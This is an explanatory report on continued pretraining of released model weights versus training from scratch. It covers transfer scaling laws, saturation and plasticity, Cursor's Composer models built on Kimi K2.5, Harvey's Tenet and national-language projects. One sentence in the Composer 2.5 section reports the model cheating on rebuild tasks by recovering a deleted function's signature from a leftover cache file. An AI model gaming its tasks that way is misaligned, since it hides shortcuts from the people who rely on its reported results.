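An early study from OpenAI measured what pretraining is worth in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models on English text and then on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. They worked out how much extra Python the second kind of model would need to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

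D_T = 1.9 × 10⁴ · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python in the further training and N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. A model with 40 million parameters and only 300,000 characters of Python performed as if it had seen about 1,000 times as much. Pretraining therefore acts as a multiplier on the target data.

The multiplier shrinks as the target data grow. Increasing the Python data tenfold raises D_T only 1.5-fold, so the multiplier falls to about 15 per cent of its previous value. Larger models benefit more from pretraining, since increasing the parameter count tenfold raises D_T 2.4-fold.

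The formula holds only when target data are scarce. With plentiful data, pretraining could hurt performance. Models with 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch, and the small pretrained models did not catch up even with far more data than they needed. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed to have hardened and could no longer absorb new information well.

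This is weak evidence about current releases. The ossified models were tiny and had been pretrained on only 24 billion characters of text, or roughly 6 billion tokens. The team had also tuned its training settings for models trained from scratch, and thought better tuning might have fixed the problem in the pretrained ones.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the length of pretraining to the formula. He fine-tuned 15 checkpoints of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on small samples from five datasets and fitted

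L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. G, the transfer gap, is the part of the loss that only target data can reduce, however long the pretraining. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional universe. The datasets differ in other ways too, so these values are only a rough guide to how far each one lies from the pretraining text. In this formula, longer pretraining lowers the loss but does not change β, the rate at which the model learns from new data.

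### Saturation

Later experiments suggest that longer pretraining does slow the model's learning. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the bases on general web text. Then they either continued pretraining on code or mathematics, or enlarged the models and trained them on more web text. The final loss followed the same form that Liew and colleagues had found for upcycling:

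L = A · D1^(−α₁) · D2^(−α₂ + α₃ log D1) + E.

As before, D1 is the number of tokens used to train the base, and D2 is the number used afterwards. The constant α₂ sets how quickly further tokens reduce the loss. The term α₃ log D1 slows that reduction for bases trained on more tokens, an effect called saturation. E is the loss that remains however much data the lab adds, and A sets the scale of the rest.

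The paper's appendix gives fitted coefficients for a version of the law that also includes model size. For stacking, which doubles a model's depth by copying all its layers, α₂ is 0.119 and α₃ is 0.003. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is about 23, so for a base trained on 10 billion tokens the exponent on D2 is

0.119 − 0.003 × 23 = 0.050.

Training on ten times as many further tokens reduces the data-dependent part of the loss by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.050) is 0.89. The table gives the same calculation for longer-trained bases and for continued pretraining on code, where α₂ is 0.126 and α₃ is 0.001.

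| Tokens used to train the base | Exponent, stacking | Gain from ten times the further tokens | Exponent, code | Gain from ten times the further tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 11% | 0.103 | 21% |
| 1 trillion | 0.036 | 8% | 0.098 | 20% |
| 15 trillion | 0.028 | 6% | 0.096 | 20% |

Saturation is severe for stacking and slight for continued pretraining on code, and the quality of the fits supports this. When Liew and Kato left out the α₃ term, the typical prediction error rose from 0.0028 to 0.0078 for stacked models, but only from 0.0016 to 0.0021 for code. The term also improved the fit when old text made up a quarter of the further training data, and when they started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, so neither change removes saturation. They also found that bases trained for longer had larger gradients during further training, which may mean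 their weights lie in a steep region of the loss where progress is difficult.

The row for 15 trillion tokens is a long extrapolation, because the largest bases in the study had seen about 74 billion tokens. The coefficients are also rounded. If α₃ for stacking were 0.0025 or 0.0035 instead of 0.003, the exponent for a 15-trillion-token base would be 0.043 or 0.013.

Liew and Kato compared training from scratch with stacking a half-billion-parameter base into a model with 1 billion parameters. The stacked models were ahead at first, whichever base they came from, but their progress slowed and the model trained from scratch overtook them. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the base, so it applies to a lab that has downloaded one. They also extrapolate to a threshold of 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter base, which is a hundred times larger than any base they tested.

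For continued pretraining on code, the paper reports no crossover. With the published coefficients and a 1-billion-parameter base trained on 74 billion tokens, training from scratch would need more than 10²¹ tokens to catch up, far more text than exists. But if α₃ were 0.0014, which also rounds to 0.001, the crossover would come after a few trillion tokens. The law therefore can't be used to predict whether a lab that keeps the base's size and moves to a new subject will ever reach the crossover.

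The law also predicts that a base with less training should eventually beat a longer-trained one, which starts ahead but improves more slowly. According to the stacking coefficients, this happens after about 4 trillion further tokens, though rounding makes that number very uncertain. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover and found no clear sign of it. After 258 billion further tokens, the stacked 1-billion-parameter model whose base was trained on 74 billion tokens still had a slightly lower loss than the one whose base was trained on 9 billion (2.162 against 2.166), though the gap had halved since 148 billion further tokens. With a much smaller model and up to 900 tokens per parameter, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. So there is no good evidence yet that a lab should choose a less-trained base over a longer-trained one of the same size.

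### Crossovers in eight languages

The clearest measured crossover for continued pretraining comes from work on languages. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a mixture of 420 languages, then trained copies of it further on one language each. They compared each copy with a model of the same size trained on that language from scratch. At 2 billion parameters, the copies were better at first in all eight languages shown, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

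The paper's main text gives the length of the base's training as 1 billion tokens, but its appendix gives 1 trillion. The appendix is almost certainly right, because 1 billion tokens would be half a token per parameter, and a model with so little training could hardly stay ahead for more than 100 billion tokens. If the base was trained on 1 trillion, the crossover came at 14 to 28 per cent of that number, close to the quarter or so that *OLMoE* found for upcycling.

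The base had seen far less text in each target language. English made up 5 per cent of its training mixture, about 50 billion tokens, and each of the other languages made up 1.4 per cent, about 14 billion. In the languages other than English, the copies stayed ahead of models trained from scratch until they had trained on at least ten times as much text in that language as the base had.

Two features of the experiment favour training from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared the two kinds of model only on the target language, which left out anything the copies retained from the other 419 languages. They also trained the copies with the same settings as the models trained from scratch, including the peak learning rate, which may not suit a model that is already trained.

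Whether training from scratch overtakes continued pretraining can depend on the learning rate. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* compared models trained on the Pile and then SlimPajama with one trained on SlimPajama from scratch. Every version that raised the learning rate and then lowered it again stayed ahead of the model trained from scratch, but a version with a constant learning rate fell behind after 200 billion tokens. The two datasets overlap, which gave the base model an unusually large advantage.

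Code Llama is another case in which the model built on released weights stayed ahead of one trained from scratch, even after further training on about a quarter as many tokens as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Training from scratch therefore does not always overtake by that point.

Training from scratch overtakes building on an existing base much sooner if the comparison includes the compute used to train the base. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned models with models trained from scratch on as many tokens as the base's training and the retraining combined. When pruning removed whole neurons or layers, training from scratch mostly matched or beat it. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) got better results from growing a mixture of experts. At equal total compute, the grown models were as good as those trained from scratch or slightly better, unless the growth came so late that little budget remained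 for further training. Neither result counts against building on downloaded weights, because the lab doesn't have to train the base itself.

### Are heavily trained models harder to adapt?

A lab also has to post-train its model, and long pretraining may make this harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-1B, a fully open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on standard benchmarks. It did about as well as a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic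 overtraining", though the drops were small.

They explain this by the weights becoming more sensitive to changes as training continues. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise damaged it. Beyond some point, the extra damage outweighed the improvement from extra training. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, and that point came earlier at higher learning rates.

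The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 2,300 for the small model when its decline began.

The number of tokens may not be the only cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute much of the effect to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which moves the weights to a region where the loss curves more sharply, so later updates do more damage. When they fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models, runs with lower fine-tuning rates kept more of the base model's abilities than runs with higher rates that had learned the new task equally well. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose a low fine-tuning rate, but Springer and colleagues warn that restricting how far the weights move can also limit what the model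 learns.

The original developer can also choose the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different levels of weight decay and found that decay stronger than the usual 0.1 made them better at learning new tasks during fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A developer that tunes for pretraining loss may therefore release a base model that adapts less well, and a downloader cannot redo that part of the training.

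Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from new data, and it can decline even when the learning rate stays constant. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Training on the other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese but later made them learn it more slowly.

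Larger models reached this turning point later. If P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the turning point came after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens. For 1 billion parameters, this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion parameters about 9 trillion. Both are consistent with the OLMo results. The three smallest models that the researchers tested on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so switching abruptly between languages cannot be the whole cause.

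The turning point marks where a model starts to learn more slowly than it did at its best. A model past that point can still learn much faster than one with random weights, so the turning point is not where training from scratch overtakes building on released weights. The decline was also gradual. A model with 27 million parameters did not become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after its first cycle until it had trained on 320 billion tokens, or about 12,000 per parameter.

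### Bases trained on 10 to 30 trillion tokens

Crossovers have been measured only for base models trained on 2 trillion tokens or fewer, but developers now train even small models on more than 10 trillion. How to extrapolate to these models depends on whether saturation follows the total number of training tokens or the number per parameter.

Liew and Kato's law uses only the total number of training tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter model both trained on 15 trillion tokens should be equally saturated. Under the plasticity formula, the turning point depends heavily on model size. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 7 billion parameters outside its embeddings, would have passed it at around 9 trillion tokens, well before the end of its training. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach it only after about 60 trillion tokens, and one with 400 billion after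 about 255 trillion. The OLMo results fit the plasticity formula better, since the larger models showed no decline at a number of tokens that hurt the smaller one. But those results concern fine-tuning, and nobody has tested either formula on a large model.

If model size matters, the largest releases are better suited to further training than their token counts suggest. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, which is within the range researchers have tested. The 8B model, at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, is far outside the range of Liew and Kato's main experiments.

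Alternatively, if the crossover stays at the same share of the base's training tokens as in *ATLAS*, it would come after about 2 to 4 trillion further tokens for a base trained on 15 trillion, and after 4 to 8 trillion for one trained on 30 trillion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 to 4 trillion tokens takes roughly 1 to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. No experiment shows that the share stays constant. The share could be higher for a lab that wants a general model, because training from scratch would have to replace everything the base knows, not just one language.

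Developers with the resources to train from scratch have still chosen to build on existing weights for runs of trillions of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 5.5 trillion tokens beyond the general Qwen2.5 models' training, 31 per cent of what those models had seen. This suggests its engineers expected that training from scratch would not do better at that scale, or at least thought the saving in compute was worth the risk. They did not publish a comparison with a model trained from scratch. Alibaba also had the original data for replay and only had to beat its own alternatives, so its choice is weak evidence of how an outsider would fare.

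The case for starting from scratch is stronger for a lab that plans to double the size of a small, heavily trained base model and then train it on trillions of tokens than for one that keeps the base model's size. Saturation was strongest for stacking in Liew and Kato's experiments, and Mallik and colleagues found that the benefit of widening a model shrinks with longer training.

### When the target text runs out first

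Many labs would run out of text before reaching the crossover. The Bielik team had 90 billion tokens of Polish for the second version of its model, less than the lowest crossover in *ATLAS*. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3 per cent as much text as English. A lab could repeat its text, but the researchers found that returns diminish after many passes.

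A shortage of data limits a model trained from scratch more than a pretrained one. When Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of Python data fixed and made the models larger, those trained from scratch stopped improving, while the pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly than they would have with more data. A lab with a small specialist collection can therefore benefit from a larger base model even without finding more text.

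*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) started from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of mostly English text, and continued pretraining it in Portuguese. The resulting model scored 27.1 on a set of Portuguese tests, while a model with the same architecture trained from scratch on twice as many Portuguese tokens scored 11.7.

A lab training from scratch could make up the shortage with English text and code, which are plentiful. It would need trillions of tokens of general data and the compute to train on them, and most of that training would repeat what had already been done to produce weights it could have downloaded.

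## What happens when a company outspends the base model's developer?

Labs that train a released model further usually spend a small fraction of what its developer spent. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it spent more. It built its programming model Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Cursor's figures imply that it then used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had.

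### Choosing the base

Cursor wanted a model that could work as an agent, editing files, running commands and searching a codebase over many steps. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor first compared three open-weight models on its own tests. One test consisted of software library questions that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. In another, the model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and Cursor counted the characters it got wrong. The third measured the model's total loss on Cursor's private code, which the base models could not have seen in training.

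| Base model | Library knowledge (%) | Errors in tracking edits (lower is better) | Loss on Cursor's code, millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. According to iTiger, Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger gave a different reason, that Kimi K2.5 had done best on perplexity tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and DeepSeek's loss is 15 per cent lower in the published table, so Sanger may have meant other tests.

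The team ignored scores on agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change a model's ability to carry out long tasks so much that these scores poorly predict the final result.

### Continued pretraining

Cursor trained the model on a mixture that was mostly code, in three phases. The first used most of the compute and trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, and the third was a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. The report does not give the number of tokens. Cursor also added new layers that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model faster to run. These layers started from random weights, and Cursor trained them to match the main model's predictions.

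The team ran a smaller experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to test whether continued pretraining would still matter after reinforcement learning. They trained three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining compute, then gave each the same brief fine-tuning and identical reinforcement learning. Versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned a higher reward after the same number of steps.

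This is useful evidence that continued pretraining and reinforcement learning add to each other, but it comes from three versions of one model and doesn't extend to comparisons between different models. If loss predicted reward equally well across different models, Cursor should have chosen DeepSeek.

### Reinforcement learning

In the next stage, the model attempted coding tasks in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use. It attempted each task several times, and training made attempts that scored above the average for that task more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

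Many labs also divide each attempt's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Cursor left this step out. Suppose one attempt fails and scores 0 while another succeeds and scores 1. Each differs from the average by 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives −1 and +1. If both attempts succeed but score 1.00 and 1.02 because of a small difference in style, the division again gives −1 and +1. Training would then weight the difference in style as heavily as the difference between failure and success.

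Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and a length penalty that rises quickly at first and then flattens. The penalty encourages short work on easy tasks without discouraging long work on hard ones. The model also learned to summarise its progress when a task grew too long for its context window. Some side effects needed correction, such as when the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

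Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, Composer 2 would owe most of its ability to earlier training. Cursor found that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose, and concluded that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. That conclusion is plausible but slightly stronger than the evidence supports. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the trained model solves it once in ten, the best score over several attempts improves even though the base model could already solve the problem.

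### Composer 2 compared with Kimi K2.5

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. Cursor therefore lists two scores for Kimi K2.5 where it can, one from its own harness and one that Moonshot published.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
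| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| CursorBench (Cursor's own test) | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |

On software repair, the gain is 8.6 points in the same harness but less than one point against Moonshot's figure. The gain on command-line tasks is large either way, at 14.4 points in the same harness and 10.9 against Moonshot's figure. The largest gain, 25 points, is on a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and ran in the environment it had trained the model for. Some of that gain probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools, which is useful in Cursor's product but is weaker evidence of programming ability elsewhere.

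Cursor published no scores for general knowledge, so it is unclear how much of it Composer 2 lost. The company may not have minded, since Sanger told Bloomberg that the model would not help with taxes or write poems, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

### What a quarter of the compute means

Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on 20 March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model had come from the base, in a post that Dataconomy reproduces. If B is the base's compute and s is its share of the total, the compute that Cursor added is

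B × (1 − s) / s.

With s at one quarter, this is 3B. Robinson's figure is approximate, so the multiple is too. A share of 30 per cent would give 2.3B, and 20 per cent would give 4B.

The Decoder reported the same figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens for the model that Moonshot later trained into K2.5, reportedly on about 15 trillion more. If all that were only a quarter of the pretraining, Cursor would have needed three times as many tokens, over 90 trillion, which is about 17 times as many as Alibaba used for the further training of Qwen2.5-Coder. Robinson's own wording, which covers all the compute, is much more plausible.

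By the 6ND rule, Moonshot's two rounds of pretraining took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so three times as much would be 1.8 × 10²⁵. Even that amount is hard to reconcile with Cursor's description. Reinforcement learning takes about 8N operations per token, 2N to generate it and 6N to learn from it, so that budget would cover nearly 70 trillion tokens of attempts. The discrepancy may arise because Cursor counted chip time instead of operations. Chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training on it, so counting by time would increase Cursor's share. Cursor might also have counted only part of Moonshot's training.

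### Composer 2.5 and the 85 per cent figure

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 and this time named the base, which was again Kimi K2.5. Cursor's product page attributes 85 per cent of the model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. The base accounts for the other 15 per cent, so Cursor added about 5.7 times the base's compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor that splits the 15 per cent equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The equal split is consistent with the two models' similar token counts and suggests that Cursor counted both rounds of Moonshot's pretraining as part of the base, at least for this model.

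If Cursor counted in the same way both times, it nearly doubled the added compute between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Scores rose from 61.7 to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and from 73.7 to 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the base model evidently still benefited from further training. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and a new way of giving feedback on individual steps, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

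### What the base still contributed

The share of compute understates what Cursor inherited, because the later stages could not have started without the earlier ones. A model with random weights would fail every coding task. Its attempts would all score the same, so none would differ from the average and reinforcement learning could not improve the model. Without a released base, Cursor would have had to do something like Moonshot's training first, for a total of 4B instead of 3B. Downloading the base saved about a quarter of that total, or 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about eight times what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B.

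Cursor also saved time by starting from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released that model in January 2026, and Composer 2 came out about two months later. Kimi K2.5 already had much of the knowledge, since it answered 83 per cent of the library questions before Cursor trained it.

We don't know how good the final model would have been with a weaker base, because Cursor hasn't published a comparison of finished models made by running the full recipe on two different bases. The Qwen experiment varied the amount of continued pretraining but kept the base the same.

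The base model also fixed Composer's size. The technical report says Composer is probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability and that there is room to improve its architecture. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Kimi K2.5's pretraining would be only about 1.5 per cent of that total, so starting from that model would save little compute, and Cursor would have to keep or work around its design.

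### Harvey's Tenet

The legal software company Harvey took a much lighter approach with Tenet, which it introduced in August 2026. Harvey applied only post-training to Moonshot's newer and larger Kimi K3, with no continued pretraining on legal text. It ran reinforcement learning on about 1,750 invented legal tasks, each with a set of documents and a marking scheme written by experts. Another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, marked the answers, so both the base and the grader were models with released weights.

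Harvey left the original weights unchanged and trained small additions to them, a method called LoRA. For a matrix W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the model uses

W + BA,

where B has 8,000 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 8,000 columns. Training then adjusts about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million. The run occupied about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or some 220,000 chip hours. Meta used 1.46 million hours, on slower chips, to pretrain the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. While Cursor added several times its base's compute, The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* judges that Tenet almost certainly falls well below the one-third mark in the European Commission's guidelines.

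Most of the scores below come from Fireworks AI, the company that provided the training platform.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark, tasks fully correct | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| The same for in-house contract work | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions | 36.0% | 36.8% |

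The gains are real but smaller than they appear. Harvey ran Tenet on APEX Agents in its own harness. Kimi K3 scores 67.5 in that harness without the additional training, so training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15 points gained. The contract test has 50 tasks, so a two-point gain means completing one more task. Differences between harnesses can exceed the effect of training. Kimi reports that K3, without the additional training, scored 26.7 per cent on a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

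Tenet improved at producing detailed, well-cited legal work but barely improved on tests of legal knowledge, as one would expect from reinforcement learning on a small number of tasks. Cursor used continued pretraining specifically to add knowledge, and spent far more on it.

### Disclosure and the House report

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 mentioned a base model without naming it. Within hours, an independent developer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers, though The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Sanger conceded that not naming the base had been "a miss". Moonshot did not object to Cursor's use of the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI.

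The Republican chairs of two US House committees also discussed the case in a 20 November 2026 report on American use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's three main examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. The chairs want a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

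The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) warn in their foreword that a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and that the result still carries the original's training and behaviour. Composer 2 supports the concern about hidden origins, since a technical slip revealed that its base was Kimi K2.5 and customers had no official way to know. It is weaker evidence that behaviour carries over, because Cursor changed all the weights in a very long training run and its report includes no test of which of Kimi K2.5's behaviours survived.

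The chairs also worry that companies will find Chinese models hard to replace. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace a model built into a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses almost at once. A company that has outspent the base model's developer has more to lose by switching. Cursor, for example, could reuse its tasks and training software with another base, but it would have to pay for most of the training again. Anysphere told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but gave no timetable.

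## What have national-language projects gained from foreign weights?

Governments that want a model for their own language usually have less compute than Cursor and much less training text than developers of English and Chinese models, so many of their projects have started from foreign weights. South Korea, however, requires the teams in its national project to start from newly initialised weights, and it dropped Naver Cloud in January 2026 for breaking that rule.

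### How many projects use released weights

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's authors, breaks down the 50 language-model projects the index listed in January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from released weights, and 4 did both.

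These totals do not show how many projects continued pretraining, because the index counts any model built on a released base. It includes K2-Think, a reasoning model that a university and a company in the United Arab Emirates built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and three uses of OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech. Each project counts once, whatever its size.

The 23 projects that build on released weights report 36 uses of a base model in total, since some use several. Llama accounts for 14 of these uses, in projects such as Chile's Latam-GPT, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Greece's Krikri. Mistral's models account for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5.

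Four of the five Qwen-based projects date from 2025. No project announced between March and December of that year used Mistral. European governments increasingly backed models trained from scratch, such as Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM. The fifth Qwen-based project, Singapore's SEA-LION, has also used Llama, but the index dates it to its 2023 launch, so these trends do not show when existing projects switch base models.

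### Preparing text and tokenizer

A project first needs text in its language. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* describes how a Brazilian team built a Portuguese corpus from three snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, about 2 per cent of which are in Portuguese. The team extracted the main text from each page and removed near-duplicates, which made up about 40 per cent of the pages. About 125 billion tokens remained.

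Tools made for English did not always work on Portuguese text. An existing classifier that picks out educational pages scored 0.48 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The team then had GPT-4o grade 120,000 Portuguese documents and used most of them to train its own classifier, which scored 0.77.

A lab must next decide whether to extend the tokenizer. A tokenizer made mainly for English may split a common Portuguese word such as "saudade" into three pieces. To add the whole word as a token, the lab has to add two vectors to the model, an input embedding and an output vector used to score the word as a possible next token.

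If these lists start out random, the model's layers receive an input unlike anything they were trained on. A common remedy is to average the lists of the old pieces:

e_new = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k.

If the three pieces have the input lists (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3), the new token starts at their average, (1, 2). Averaging the output lists the same way makes the new token's score start as the average of its pieces' scores. This start is rough, because the model learned to predict the pieces one after another and must now predict the whole word at once. A lab may therefore train the new lists for a while before it unfreezes the rest of the model, as the Bielik team did when it replaced Qwen's tokenizer.

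Adding 10,000 tokens to Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary creates about 82 million new weights, 1 per cent of the model. If the larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens in a document by 40 per cent, as Bielik's Polish tokenizer did for one text, the model would need about 40 per cent less compute to read the document, and two thirds more text would fit in its context window. But each new token needs enough examples in the training text, and a project with little text may not have them.

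Changing the tokenizer also makes comparisons harder. If a new tokenizer needs 40 per cent fewer tokens for the same text, 100 billion of its tokens cover as much text as 167 billion of the old ones. Loss per token is not comparable either, because each new token carries more text and is harder to predict. Researchers can instead compare the total loss divided by the number of characters.

Portuguese projects have differed on whether to change the tokenizer. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, kept the original tokenizers of TinyLlama and Llama 2. They note that the developers of Cabrita, an earlier model, adapted the tokenizer of OpenLLaMA 3B and trained the model on about 7 billion tokens. No direct comparison shows which choice was better. Extending the tokenizer probably matters less for Portuguese than for Burmese or Khmer, which use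 different scripts from English and share few word pieces with it.

Many projects also mix in English text as replay, to preserve the mathematics, code and general knowledge that the base model learned mostly in English. The Brazilian team trained on Portuguese alone and tested only in Portuguese, so its results do not show how much of its English ability the model lost.

### A Portuguese model with and without inherited weights

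The Brazilian team also used its corpus for one of the few direct comparisons between foreign weights and random ones. It trained TinyLlama further on the corpus to produce a model called Curió, and trained the same architecture from random weights on the same text.

The test combines 14 Portuguese tasks. For each task, the score is

100 × (result − chance) / (maximum − chance),

so guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

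| Model | English tokens | Portuguese tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1 trillion | – | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama, trained for longer | 2 trillion | – | 20.9 |
| Curió, from TinyLlama | 1 trillion | 120 billion | 27.1 |
| From scratch, one pass | – | 120 billion | 11.7 |
| From scratch, two passes | – | 240 billion | 14.9 |
| Tucano, from scratch | – | 250 billion | 14.9 |

Curió scored 15.4 points higher than the model trained from scratch on the same Portuguese text. Even TinyLlama, which was trained only on English, did better than the models trained only on Portuguese. Half of the 14 tasks are translations of existing datasets, which may have favoured models trained on English.

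Portuguese text improved TinyLlama's score about 23 times as much per token as additional English text did. A second trillion tokens of English raised the score by 3.5 points, while 120 billion tokens of Portuguese raised it by 9.7.

Curió also inherited a trillion tokens of training. By the 6ND rule, training the base took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and each pass through the Portuguese corpus took 7.9 × 10²⁰. Including the base, Curió used more than nine times as much compute as the model trained from scratch on one pass. The comparison is fair for a project that can download TinyLlama, but it does not show that training first on English and then on Portuguese is a better use of a fixed amount of compute. To test that, the team would have needed to train a third model from scratch on both languages together.

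Some details of the experiment may also have widened the gap. The run from scratch used a different learning rate schedule, and its scores fluctuated widely between checkpoints. The continued run started from a checkpoint saved in the middle of TinyLlama's training, which is usually easier to train further than the finished weights most developers release. Still, Tucano, which a separate team trained on a different corpus of similar size, also scored 14.9, so a poor training run is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

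Tucano's developers trained their original models from scratch, but for Tucano 2 they continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen3 models on Portuguese text.

### Getting more from scarce text

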